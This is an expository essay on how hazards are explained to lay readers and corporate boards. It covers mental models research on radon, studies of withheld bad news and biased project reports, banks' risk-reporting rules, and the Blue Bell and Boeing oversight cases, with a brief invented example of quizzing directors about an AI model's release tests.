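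Writers can use similar reasoning to choose what goes into a short document. In *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, another chapter of their book, Morgan and colleagues recommend including the facts that would have the greatest effect on the most readers. Suppose 80% of homeowners don't know that radon comes from uranium, but learning this would lead only 1 in 50 of them to test their homes. Telling everyone would change the decisions of 1.6%. If 30% think that nobody can fix a contaminated house, and half of them would test once they learned otherwise, correcting that belief would change the decisions of 15%, so it should take priority, although an expert might well have put the uranium first.

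Merz's calculation assumes that readers start out knowing nothing and need only a few numbers. But many readers already have beliefs about the hazard, and some want to know how it works so they can follow an argument about it. Directors also need to know how it works, because they have to question managers whose numbers they can't check.

### How the method works

The researchers first ask experts to draw an influence diagram, which shows the factors that affect the outcome and connects them with arrows. An arrow means that knowing one factor should change a person's prediction of another, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* explains. A simplified diagram for radon has one main chain:

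uranium in the soil → radon under the house → radon indoors → dose to the lungs → lung cancer

Other arrows join the chain at several points. Cracks in the foundation and closed windows raise the indoor level, more hours at home raise the dose, and smoking raises the risk of cancer. The homeowner's choices about whether to test and repair also belong in the diagram.

The next step is to interview readers. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013), in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, advise starting with an open request such as "tell us about climate change," followed by prompts such as "can you tell me more about that?" Specific questions come last because they teach interviewees about the topic. When interviewers asked what people had heard about smart electricity meters, many expected the meters to give them advice on saving power and a reading for each appliance. Utilities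 wanted the meters partly so that they could charge more at peak hours. An interviewer who mentioned this early would not have discovered the misunderstanding.

Interviewers also have to avoid correcting people, which Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom find especially hard for subject experts. The engineer who ran a test is therefore probably the wrong person to interview directors about it.

At least two people then compare each transcript with the experts' diagram and record which factors the interviewee mentioned, missed or misunderstood. New beliefs usually stop appearing after 10 to 15 interviews. If 20% of readers hold a belief and would mention it when asked, there is a 93% chance that it comes up at least once in 12 interviews. For a belief held by 5% of readers, the chance is 46%.

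A small number of interviews can't show how common a belief is. If 4 of 12 people mention it, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. The researchers therefore follow up with a larger survey, using true-or-false statements in the interviewees' own words. Respondents rate their confidence in each answer from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. Writers should pay attention to wrong answers that people are sure of and to right answers that people doubt, since someone who doubts a fact may not act on it.

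Researchers draft the message only after these steps. Testers then ask a few readers to say whatever comes to mind as they read, which can reveal sentences they misinterpret and questions the draft leaves unanswered. Experts check that the revisions are still accurate. Finally, the researchers randomly assign people to read either the new message or something else, then compare what the groups understand and do.

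### What people believed about radon

Radon causes more than 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, according to *Comparing Communication Methods to Increase Radon Knowledge and Home Testing* (2023). About one home in 15 has radon levels above the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) recommended limit, but 82% of housing units have never been tested.

According to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, people in the interviews assumed that radon contaminated a house for a long time, like the chemicals at a toxic waste site. Experts had not thought to address this belief, which is wrong because half of any radon in a room decays within four days. The level therefore falls once a contractor stops more from getting in. Bostrom writes in *Risk Perceptions* that some people also thought most exposure came from mining or industrial waste, when the main source is the soil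 under the house.

Someone who believes that radon damage is permanent has a good reason not to test. They would expect a high reading to bring worry and perhaps a lower sale price, and to be unable to do anything about either. Stronger warnings about lung cancer could make things worse. Bostrom argues that describing how serious a risk is without explaining how to control it can cause needless anxiety.

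Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) used the method to design two radon brochures in *Designing Risk Communications*. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Risk Communications* (1994), they compared these brochures with the EPA's official guide by having people think aloud, solve problems and answer true-or-false questions. Readers of all three brochures recalled simple facts about equally well, but readers of the new ones did much better at working out what to advise a neighbor with a high radon reading. Granger Morgan, one of the four researchers, had described the comparison in *Scientific American* in 1993.

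Recall is easier to test than understanding, and a company that quizzed its directors on the facts in a board paper might wrongly conclude that they understood it. The researchers who wrote the brochures also devised the problems used to test them, so the evidence for the brochures would be stronger if someone else had done the testing.

*Communicating radon risk effectively*, an earlier government evaluation, compared the official guide with four experimental booklets and a one-page fact sheet. It measured how much people learned, whether their sense of the risk matched the radon level in their home, and whether they felt they knew enough to decide about repairs. None of the booklets was clearly best on all three measures, so which one looks best depends on the measure used. The fact sheet did poorly on all three. This is a reason to doubt one-page board summaries, although a better fact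 sheet might have done well.

*A Citizen's Guide to Radon* (EPA, 2009) has since addressed the mistaken belief by stating plainly that homeowners can fix a radon problem.

### From beliefs to behavior

Correcting a belief does not always change what people do. *Contributions of the radonorm project to European and international radiation protection research* (2025) reports that in Slovenia, knowing about radon was only weakly linked to intending to test or repair a home. People's intentions depended more on how serious they thought the consequences were, whether they felt at risk themselves, and what their family and friends were doing.

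AARST, an American association of radon professionals, notes that writing directly to householders had never raised testing rates above 20% in earlier randomized trials. Timmons and Lunn (2023), in *Behaviourally-informed household communications increase uptake of radon tests*, sent different letters to 3,500 Irish households in high-radon areas. The new letters substantially increased testing. They combined several techniques from behavioral research, including appeals to reciprocity and risks stated as numerical frequencies. Timmons and Lunn did not base the letters on mental models interviews, so the trial shows that messages developed in other ways can also work.

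The best-known behavioral trial of a message based on such interviews concerned sexual health. Schools were teaching teenage girls to abstain from sex, but some interviewees thought abstinence allowed anal sex, which carries a higher risk of infection. Many also felt they had little control over what happened with a partner, and more facts about disease would not have helped much with that. The researchers therefore made an interactive video that taught girls how to negotiate with partners as well as how to reduce the risks.

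The psychologist Julie Downs and colleagues published a randomized trial of the video in 2004. According to Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom's summary, the video increased abstinence, increased condom use among those who had sex, and made infections less likely over the following six months. The trial relied heavily on the girls' self-reports. One comparison group received the same content as a book, so part of the benefit may have come from the video format rather than the interviews.

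### Interviewing executives

Busy professionals are harder to interview than homeowners. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* (2025) used questionnaires instead of interviews because the participants had so little time. The first questionnaire kept the open questions, which preserves some of the method's value, but with a questionnaire researchers can't immediately follow up on odd answers, which may be the most useful ones an executive gives.

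Executives' beliefs about a hazard mattered in several of the disasters and losses already described. During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham asked by e-mail whether foam was too light to endanger the shuttle. Senior people at UBS trusted AAA ratings. A few open-ended interviews before the flight or the financial crash could have revealed these beliefs early enough to discuss them.

A board is small enough for an interviewer to talk to every member, so there is no need for a representative sample or a follow-up survey. But it is hard to promise anonymity to ten people who know one another, and a director may not want to look ignorant in front of the company's staff. An outside interviewer could report the beliefs without saying who held them.

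Asking the same questions at a board meeting would not work as well. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom advise against using focus groups to study what individuals understand, because people tend to hold back beliefs that the rest of the group doesn't share. A director who is the only one to misunderstand a test, or to notice a flaw in it, has the same reason to keep quiet.

The interviews also cost money, mostly for transcribing and coding. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom reply that the method need not be expensive, because researchers have already studied what people need to know about many subjects. Such research helps less with a new AI model than with influenza. A company could save money by interviewing its directors once a year instead of before every release, since their beliefs about what a test shows probably won't change much between models.

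Opinion surveys cost less than interviews but do not measure how people understand a hazard. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. A director could agree with either group and still misunderstand what a safety test measures.

### An illustration: before an AI release

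The following interview is invented and untested. Suppose an AI company must decide whether to release a model that might help with cyberattacks. Its experts' diagram would include the model's ability, the people who could get access to it, the safeguards, the monitoring and the possible harm. The test score would be a separate factor with two arrows pointing to it, one from the model's ability and one from how hard the testers tried. A low score could mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough.

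An interviewer could ask each director these questions in order:

| Question | Answer that suggests a gap | What the board paper should explain |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me how the company decides whether a model is safe to release." | "It has to pass an exam." | Who chose the tasks, and what tools and time the model had |
| "What do you learn when a model passes the cyberattack test?" | "That it can't do it." | What the testers tried, and how often the model could succeed despite the result |
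| "What could make that result out of date?" | "Only a new model." | How users might get more out of the same model with better tools or instructions |
| "If it could do it, what would stop someone?" | "The safeguards." | How testers attacked the safeguards, and how often they got through |
| "What could the company do if it found a problem after release?" | "Nothing, it's too late." | Whether the company could restrict or withdraw the model, and how quickly |

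The second answer is the most dangerous because a director who believes that passing means "can't" would see no reason to ask about safeguards. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 40 trials about 13% of the time. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 50 attempts with that model would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

The last answer resembles the belief that radon is permanent. The answer is correct if people can download the model, because the company can't take back the copies. But if the model runs only on the company's computers, the company can restrict it, and a director who doesn't know this may see little point in paying for monitoring.

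Some answers will reflect disagreements rather than mistakes. A director who understands the 5% figure and would still release the model has a different view of the benefits or of how much risk to accept. Bostrom warns that misconceptions and disagreements can be hard to tell apart, so the interviewer should ask for the director's reasons before recording an error.

### When the experts' model is wrong

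The method compares readers' beliefs with a diagram drawn by experts, who may be wrong. In Kenya, researchers studied why farmers rejected a chemical dip that would disinfect poultry carcasses. Consumers were afraid of the chemicals and did not want to buy the treated meat. The farmers understood this but the experts had not known it, so the right response was to correct the diagram.

The interviews caught that error because the farmers and their customers knew something the experts didn't. Interviews are less likely to catch a technical error that only specialists would notice. Fischhoff calls even the most sophisticated risk analyses "exercises in disciplined guesswork." Bostrom lists common faults in experts' work, such as leaving out human error, overlooking failures with a shared cause, and trusting the analysis too much. Experts' views also vary with where they work. University scientists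 tend to rate the risks of nuclear power and radioactive waste higher than scientists who work as business consultants.

The choice of measure can also hide a value judgment. Fischhoff points out that counting years of life lost instead of deaths gives more weight to hazards that kill young people, and so can change which hazard ranks as worse. A diagram that ends in "expected financial loss" would leave out harm to people who can't sue the company.

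One precaution is to have experts from outside the team draw their own diagram and to show the board where it differs from the team's. This won't help if all the experts make the same mistake. At UBS, an interviewer who treated the risk staff's beliefs as correct would have recorded an executive's doubts about AAA ratings as a misconception.

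## Studies of bad news moving up an organization

Even executives who understand a hazard well can decide badly if the people who find a problem don't report it. Psychologists have studied this reluctance since about 1970, first among strangers in laboratories and later among employees and their bosses. Laboratory researchers could often watch what people did, but workplace researchers usually have to rely on employees' own accounts, which may leave out problems the employees also hid from their bosses.

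### The MUM effect

In 1970 Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people for a supposed comparison of deodorants. During the task, participants overheard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home immediately. One group heard that there was very good news for him, and the other that there was very bad news. Lester then walked in. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, nine people in the good-news group gave him the full message at once, compared with two in the bad-news group. Others told him to call home but not what kind of news to expect. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages." Propaganda for Change's *Stay away from bad news!* (2014), a student's summary of the experiment, reports that all but one person passed on the message after Lester prompted them.

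*On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) measured how long people wait before giving bad news. In 165 pairs of women, one member of each pair marked the other's "social perception test" and then told her the score. The experimenter had secretly replaced the answers so that the score was either 30% or 85%. Women who had to report the low score waited longer before speaking, whether the other woman was a friend or a stranger. They were also the only ones who questioned whether the test was valid. An engineer who has to report a failed test may likewise start by finding fault with the test.

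Dibble puts the typical correlation in such experiments at 0.3 to 0.4. In the middle of that range, a person with good news would speak sooner than a person with bad news about 70% of the time. The effect is therefore easy to detect in a group, but it doesn't predict what any one employee will do.

Researchers disagree about why people hesitate to deliver bad news. The Decision Lab describes an experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson in which people were slower to deliver bad test results than good ones, but only if they thought the test-taker could see them. That suggests they cared mainly about how they came across. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked students to imagine knowing whether a close friend had passed an exam the friend needed to graduate. Among the 309 students whose answers he analyzed, fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better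 than fear of blame did. But the students only imagined the conversation, and the finding may not apply to employees reporting to a boss, who is seldom a close friend.

Employees also depend on their bosses for pay and promotion. *A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News* describes another imagined scenario, in which 275 students said how likely they were to pass on news. Those who depended on the recipient said they were more likely than the others to pass on good news and less likely to pass on bad news.

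### What employees keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees for 25 to 45 minutes each. Thirty-four of them (85%) said that at least once they had felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

The most common subject they avoided was the performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Problems with how the organization worked came next, at 35%. One man at a nonprofit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything." The interviewees gave these reasons for their silence, among others:

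| Reason | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Being new, young or junior | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |

The 85% figure is easy to misuse because it counts people who had ever kept quiet, not the share of problems that went unreported, and it includes complaints about pay. The interviewees were part-time MBA students who volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, which may have attracted people with experiences to report. Their reasons for keeping quiet are more useful than the rate, because different reasons need different remedies. For example, protecting people from punishment does not help those who think nobody will act.

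Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. An executive might therefore hear nothing about a fault that a whole department is discussing.

### Biased reports on software projects

Software projects are a good place to study how bad news gets softened, because managers have to report progress regularly and a project's true state usually becomes clear at launch. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) summarizes 14 studies on the subject for executives. The best-known result is that project managers bias their status reports 60% of the time, and the bias is more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

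The same researchers treat the 60% figure more cautiously in a longer paper, *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014). They explain that it comes from work on high-risk projects. That work drew on a simulation model, the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers, so the figure should not be read as a count of reports checked against the facts. Even at face value, it would mean that roughly 40% of reports were too optimistic, 20% were too pessimistic and 40% were unbiased. An executive who assumed that every project was worse than reported would be wrong about many of them.

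For the longer paper, Keil and colleagues studied nine projects in one American state, where an oversight board could cut off a project's money. They conducted 118 interviews with 95 people, including project staff, contractors, users and the board's own reviewers. When they chose the projects, the board rated eight green and one yellow. The researchers found misreporting in all but one.

Little of the misreporting was outright lying. One team reported unfinished work as complete, then moved what was left into a "phase 2" and a "phase 3" that the auditors would not examine. Another met its deadlines by dropping features without mentioning this in its status reports. A third reported delays without explaining them, and had spent half its contractor budget when it had delivered 10% of the system. Staff on the largest project the researchers describe, which had cost more than $25 million, answered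 only the questions they were asked and called this "self-censoring."

This is stronger evidence than a survey because the researchers heard from both the people writing the reports and the people checking them. But the study covers only one state government, and the oversight board sponsored it.

Surveys can cover more projects but rely on people's accounts of their own bias. In Anandasivam and Premm's survey of 91 professionals in government agencies, respondents were more likely to slant their reports on projects that were large, important and short of controls. If that is right, the reports that executives most need are among the least reliable. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* adds that project managers slanted their reports more when the executive in charge had more power over their careers. Companies often put a senior executive in charge of an important project to help it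 succeed, but this may also make it harder to find out how the project is going.

### Why a vague rating can be rational

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed mathematically in 1982 that a vague report can also be the best that two sensible people can manage when they want different things. In their model, a sender knows a fact that a receiver has to act on. The receiver can't check what the sender says, lying carries no penalty, and both know how much their preferences differ.

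Suppose a product needs between 0 and 100 more days of safety work. Only the project manager knows the exact number, and the board considers every number in that range equally likely. The board wants to delay the launch by the number of days the work needs, while the manager wants a delay 10 days shorter. Each is less happy the further the delay is from the one they want.

If the board believed any number it heard, a manager whose product needed 50 days would report 40. The board would expect this and add 10 days, so the manager would report 30. The board would then have to add more, so no exact figure is credible.

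Managers can have no reason to lie when they choose between two broad ratings. Suppose "short" means a product needs a delay of under 70 days and "long" means it needs 70 to 100. The board responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 35 days for "short" and 85 for "long." Each manager wants a delay 10 days shorter than the product needs. A manager whose product needs 60 days wants 50, which is closer to 35 than to 85, and so truthfully reports "short." A manager whose product needs 80 days wants 70, which is closer to 85, and so truthfully reports "long."

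A finer scale breaks down. With three equal bands, the board would delay by about 17, 50 or 83 days. A manager whose product needed 40 days would want 30, which is closer to 17 than to 50, and so would choose the lowest rating instead of the correct one. Moving the boundaries does not help while the two sides are 10 days apart. The number of ratings that can work depends on how much they disagree:

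| Difference between the delays they want | Most ratings the board can believe |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 |
| 5 days | 3 |
| 10 days | 2 |
| 25 days or more | 1, so the rating contains no information |

A company that replaces "low, medium, high" with a ten-point scale may learn nothing more, because people will misuse the extra points. To learn more, it has to bring the interests of the board and the people reporting to it closer together, or make the ratings checkable. Attaching the test record lets the board have someone compare the rating with the results.

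The vagueness also hurts the manager. Under the two-rating system, the delay is about 20 days from what the manager wants, compared with 10 days if the board always knew the truth, by a standard measure that gives extra weight to large misses. A manager therefore has good reason to accept a rule requiring an exact, checkable report before the results come in, but would rather not have that rule after a bad result.

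Real people are often more honest than the model predicts. When Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang had people play a version of the game in 2006, senders revealed more than they would have if they had cared only about their own payoffs. Vague ratings can also come from forgetfulness, which a reminder fixed in experiments by Graeber and colleagues. A company could try a reminder first, because it takes almost no effort. If the ratings stay vague, conflicting interests are a more likely cause.

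### Evidence on remedies

No one seems to have tested the usual remedies against one another in real companies, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Anonymous channels should help people who fear a label or punishment. Bond and Anderson's participants stopped hesitating when they thought nobody could see them. But anonymity does not always remove the reluctance to pass on bad news. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes a field experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transportation in five European cities. The finders were strangers who had nothing to fear from the recipient, yet when the message was important, they returned more of the postcards with good news than with bad in every city except Madrid.

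Anonymity also seems to matter less than trust. Keil and colleagues describe a study in which practicing managers considered whether they would report a failing project, given factors such as anonymity, management's responsiveness and trust in their supervisor. Trust had the strongest effect, though the project was hypothetical. An anonymous warning may also be easier to dismiss. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes an experiment with 60 students in which the messenger's credibility affected whether readers thought a negative report was relevant. A company that accepts anonymous warnings should therefore encourage people to attach evidence that readers can judge without knowing who sent it.

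A separate reporting line to the board bypasses the powerful executive whose project is in trouble, but the people who run it still depend on the project's staff for information. In five of the nine state projects, Keil and colleagues saw growing distrust between staff and auditors. Staff thought the auditors were unfair and told them less. The auditors took this as deception or incompetence and asked for more, which made the staff more defensive. On the largest project, the distrust began after the agency built an earlier system without the oversight board's approval. The board publicly interrogated the agency's new technology chief about it, and the staff expected the same treatment from then on.

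This does not show that audits cause misreporting, because auditors also look harder at teams that have already hidden something. In Anandasivam and Premm's survey, by contrast, people slanted their reports more where controls were lacking. The one project with honest reports suggests how both findings could be true. Its managers were angry that auditors insisted on attending their monthly meetings, but the two groups spent time agreeing on what the reports should contain. A board that sets up a separate reporting line could begin with a similar agreement.

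Even a warning from outside may change nothing. A consulting firm reportedly gave a clear warning about the American health insurance website HealthCare.gov in March 2013, and some senior White House officials heard about it in April, but the site still failed at its launch that October. Many auditors told Keil and his colleagues that executives played down or ignored their reports. People with no official role fared worse still in a follow-up to the student experiment, which somewhat supports giving a named person the job of warning executives.

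There is little direct evidence for recording dissent, but the case for it is good. After Thiokol's reversal on the Challenger launch, for example, a record would have shown people who were not on the call that engineers still objected. A record can also mark the dissenter as a troublemaker. A chair can reduce this risk by asking everyone to write down their main concern before the discussion, so that the record doesn't single out the one person who speaks up. If most silent employees are right that their colleagues share their worries, several people will write down the same concern.

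Research gives more support to assigned critics, or devil's advocates. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that groups given a critique of a plan did better than groups given only an expert's recommendation. But in a 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than role-players did. Crawford and Sobel's reasoning suggests another weakness. An assigned critic will object to every proposal, so the board can learn from the critic's argument but not from the fact that the critic objected. The board learns more when an engineer at an AI company opposes a release without being asked to.

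Leaders who want bad news can also try to seem open to it. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, who found that people keep quiet partly because they feel powerless. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was much weaker among people who thought their supervisor was open to input. The Decision Lab describes an older survey of more than 300 utility employees that similarly linked trust in a supportive supervisor to less distortion. Employees who speak up and get a good response may come to see their boss as open, so the surveys can't show which came first.

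Asking for objections is not enough, as the silence on the Challenger call showed. When Dibble's students imagined a friend asking them directly about the exam, those with bad news still rated their reluctance at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 2.3 for those with good news. But nearly all of Rosen and Tesser's participants passed on the message once Lester asked them about something specific. People find it harder to stay silent when asked "Which test result worries you most?" than when asked "Does anyone disagree?" The executive could also ask for the answer by e-mail. Dibble cites an experiment by Stephanie Sussman and Lee Sproull in which people who delivered bad news that way distorted it less.

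## Rules on what boards must be told, and how well they are met

Some reporting to the board is compulsory, whereas a company can choose whether to record dissent or set up an anonymous channel. Bank supervisors have detailed rules for the risk reports that directors receive. Courts in Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, let shareholders sue directors who made no real effort to learn about their company's most serious risks.

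### Why supervisors wrote rules for risk reports

When the financial crisis began in 2007, many banks could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower or market failed. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) attributes this to inadequate computer systems and poorly organized data.

Suppose a bank will risk at most $1 billion on any one corporate group. Its Frankfurt branch has lent $400 million to the parent company, its London traders have $350 million at stake in derivatives with a subsidiary, and its New York office owns $300 million of another subsidiary's bonds. Each figure is well below the limit, but the total is $1.05 billion. If each office uses its own system and its own name for the customer, staff have to find and match the entries by hand. That could take days, and the group might fail before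 they finish.

The document, usually called BCBS 239, contains 14 principles in four groups:

| Principles | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Governance, data architecture and computer systems |
| 3–6 | Adding up risk data accurately, completely, on time and in response to new questions |
| 7–11 | Reports: accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity and usefulness, frequency, distribution |
| 12–14 | What supervisors should do |

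The first 11 apply to banks, and the largest international banks had until January 2016 to comply. A bank may leave information out of a report only if it would not have affected anyone's decision. This is close to the standard that Barrett and colleagues take from Catherine Elgin, and it has the same weakness, because whoever decides what to omit has to guess what would have changed a director's mind.

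### The five principles on reporting

Accuracy mostly means that the figures in a report match the bank's records. Staff have to reconcile the two, check for implausible values, and report any errors. The Basel Committee accepts that the results of models and stress tests are approximations, and tells banks to set expectations for how reliable they should be. But it doesn't ask banks to give a range for each estimate, so a board could receive a reconciled figure with no sign of how uncertain it is. Directors should also know about any gaps in the totals, such as a missing subsidiary.

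To be comprehensive, a report has to cover every significant type of risk and divide credit risk by borrower, country and industry. It should compare the bank's exposures with the board's limits, look ahead as well as back, and recommend action where appropriate. It should also give the status of actions the board has already agreed. This principle requires banks to report their positions along with their risk measures, which would probably have helped at UBS.

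Reports also have to be easy to understand, yet full enough to support a decision. A report for the board combines more figures and shows less detail than one for a trading desk, so the Committee says staff need to interpret more of it in words. Directors must tell management if the balance is wrong, and the bank must periodically ask them whether the reports are relevant and appropriate. Asking will reveal which reports confuse directors, but a few open-ended interviews would better reveal which ones they have misread.

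The board sets the frequency of reports according to how fast each risk can change. In a crisis, it may need some figures within the day. Slow preparation can also leave the board with old figures. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found that many monthly risk reports took 40 working days or more to prepare. At that pace, directors would get the end-of-January figures in late March and nothing newer until late April, when those figures would be almost 12 weeks old.

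The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) advises that a bank generally can't react in time if a monthly or quarterly report takes more than 20 working days to produce. Even within this limit, a monthly report could leave directors with figures nearly eight weeks old just before the next one arrived.

The principle on distribution requires banks to get reports to the right people quickly, keep them confidential, and check periodically that the recipients get them on time. This would not have helped before the Challenger launch, because a distribution list is useful only after somebody has decided to include a problem in a report.

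For the bank in the example, a few sentences could satisfy much of this: "If this group fails, we could lose up to $1.05 billion, which is $50 million over your limit. The figure is from Friday and leaves out our Brazilian subsidiary, which may add as much as $40 million. We recommend no new lending to the group until we are back under the limit." These sentences are easy to write, but many banks still struggle to produce the numbers in them.

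### The compliance record

The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2023) reports how supervisors rated 31 of the world's largest banks on each principle, using data from June 2022. Only two banks fully complied with every principle, more than six years after the original deadline, and no principle was fully met by all 31. The previous review, published in April 2020, found no fully compliant banks.

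Most banks were closer to full compliance than the figure of two out of 31 implies. They scored 3 or 4 across the principles, and a 3 means that only minor work remains. A bank counts as fully compliant only if it gets the top mark on all 11 principles. If each bank had an independent 80% chance of a top mark on each principle, only about three of the 31 would be fully compliant.

Between 2019 and 2022, average scores fell for the timeliness of data and the accuracy of reports, and barely changed for clarity. One bank got the lowest possible score for governance, meaning it had not adopted that principle. Some of the decline may reflect better detection, because supervisors in some countries had begun inspecting banks more closely and the pandemic had exposed weaknesses.

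Banks tended to rate themselves more highly than their supervisors did. Some had considered themselves fully compliant for years while running long programs to fix serious data problems. The Basel Committee found that most of these banks interpreted the principles narrowly, so they did not count their wider data problems as noncompliance. A director who hears that the bank is "BCBS 239 compliant" should therefore ask who made that judgment and which reports it covers.

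More recent findings from Europe are not much better. In the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP*, an annual review that covered 105 banks, supervisors call progress on risk data and reporting "slow and insufficient" and criticize boards for not making it a priority. Risk data and reporting accounted for 20% of the new measures they imposed to improve banks' governance and risk management. Average governance scores still improved slightly, helped at some retail lenders by better risk reporting.

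By May 2026 the ECB had also fined J.P. Morgan SE, the American bank's main European Union subsidiary, €12.18 million for errors in its reports to supervisors. The bank had understated its risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for risk). GRC Report's *ECB Fines J.P. Morgan €12.18 Million After Years of Capital Misreporting* explains that this made its capital ratios look too high. For example, a bank with €10 billion of capital and €62.5 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 16%, but if it reports only €50 billion of those assets, the ratio appears to be 20%.

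The ECB found serious negligence in J.P. Morgan's misreporting of its capital requirements, and internal controls that had not caught the errors in time. According to FF News' *ECB Sanctions J.P. Morgan for Misreporting Capital Requirements*, the breaches lasted up to 21 consecutive quarters, or more than five years. The penalty was for reports to the supervisor, so it does not show what the bank's directors saw. But capital ratios are among the figures boards rely on most, and directors who used the same calculations would also have been misled.

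### Why progress is slow

Better data costs money now, and the benefits come later, if at all. In 2013 the Basel Committee warned that banks might lose interest as memories of the financial crisis faded, and its later findings suggest that some did. Many banks set up programs to comply but gave them too little money or attention from senior people.

The technical work is also hard. Large banks often have old systems that don't work well together, and several still lack common definitions for their data. One bank in the 2023 review had built separate data stores across its businesses and countries. Some of the data was duplicated and some was never used, and the bank had to list all the stores before deciding which to close. Banks have also expanded their programs to cover new risks and other kinds of reports, which delays completion even when the work is going well.

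Supervisors share the blame because they mostly responded to failures by sending letters or ordering independent reviews. They very rarely demanded extra capital or restricted payments to shareholders, even where banks had made little progress. A bank could reasonably conclude that paying for another review was cheaper than replacing its systems.

The ECB now threatens to be stricter. Under its guide, one or two executives at each bank should take responsibility for the data rules, and the board should receive regular measures of data quality. Banks that miss deadlines may face fines or higher capital requirements, and in severe cases the ECB may remove directors. These penalties give directors a personal reason to care about the data rules, but they could also encourage staff to hide problems from the board and supervisors, as some staff on the state software projects hid them from auditors.

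### Whether compliance improves decisions

Neither the Basel Committee nor the ECB has shown that compliant banks make better decisions. In 2013 the Committee expected the principles to reduce losses and believed the benefits would exceed the costs. It also told supervisors to check whether the principles were achieving their aims. But the 2023 review measures compliance, not whether banks avoided losses or made better decisions. The banks' ratings are anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether banks with higher scores lost less in later crises.

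The ECB cites industry studies that find economic benefits, including some by McKinsey and Deloitte, which advise banks on this kind of work. It also admits that banks rarely keep systematic records of losses caused by bad data. That makes the benefits hard to measure and probably helps explain why boards put off paying for the work.

Following the principles should still bring some benefit. A board can't enforce a limit on lending to one group if nobody can add up the loans, and supervisors saw banks resort to slow manual work to produce detailed figures during the pandemic. The principles are less likely to help when everyone shares a false belief, as at UBS, because a better system would give the board the same mistaken information sooner.

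Supervisors already run "fire drills," in which a bank must produce risk figures for an imagined crisis at short notice. They could extend these drills by giving directors the resulting report and asking what they would do. If directors at banks with high compliance scores made better choices, that would be direct evidence for the rules. Only two banks comply fully, so supervisors would have to compare banks with higher and lower scores rather than compliant and noncompliant ones.

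### Blue Bell's missing listeria reports

Most companies outside banking have no such rulebook for their board papers. Delaware law sets a much more general duty, which dates from a 1996 case about the health care company Caremark. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them the information they need. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors made no such effort, or set up a system and then consciously ignored its warnings.

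Shareholders rarely won such cases, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty harder to ignore. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made nothing else, caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder sued the directors. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court allowed it to continue.

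According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers learned of ten positive tests for listeria in 2014, but the board's minutes don't show that anyone told the directors. The directors had received some favorable information about food safety, which may have been worse than none because it gave them a reason not to ask.

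Blue Bell argued that it had to follow federal and state food safety rules, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court replied that neither fact showed that the board itself was monitoring food safety. It called food safety "mission critical" because a company that sells only ice cream can't survive if people are afraid to eat it.

### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery let their main claims against the directors proceed.

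The complaint resembled the one against Blue Bell. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. Managers had no duty to report on it, and employees had no way to take safety complaints to the board. The company's internal safety review group did not report to the directors. When managers did brief the board about the 737 MAX, they focused on production, schedules and sales.

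The shareholders also alleged that the directors ignored a warning. The first crash was public knowledge, but the board did not hold a call about it until 25 days later, and attendance was optional. According to the complaint, the directors treated the crash mainly as a public relations problem and did not seriously consider grounding the aircraft. The court allowed this claim too, so the case covered both ways of breaching the duty.

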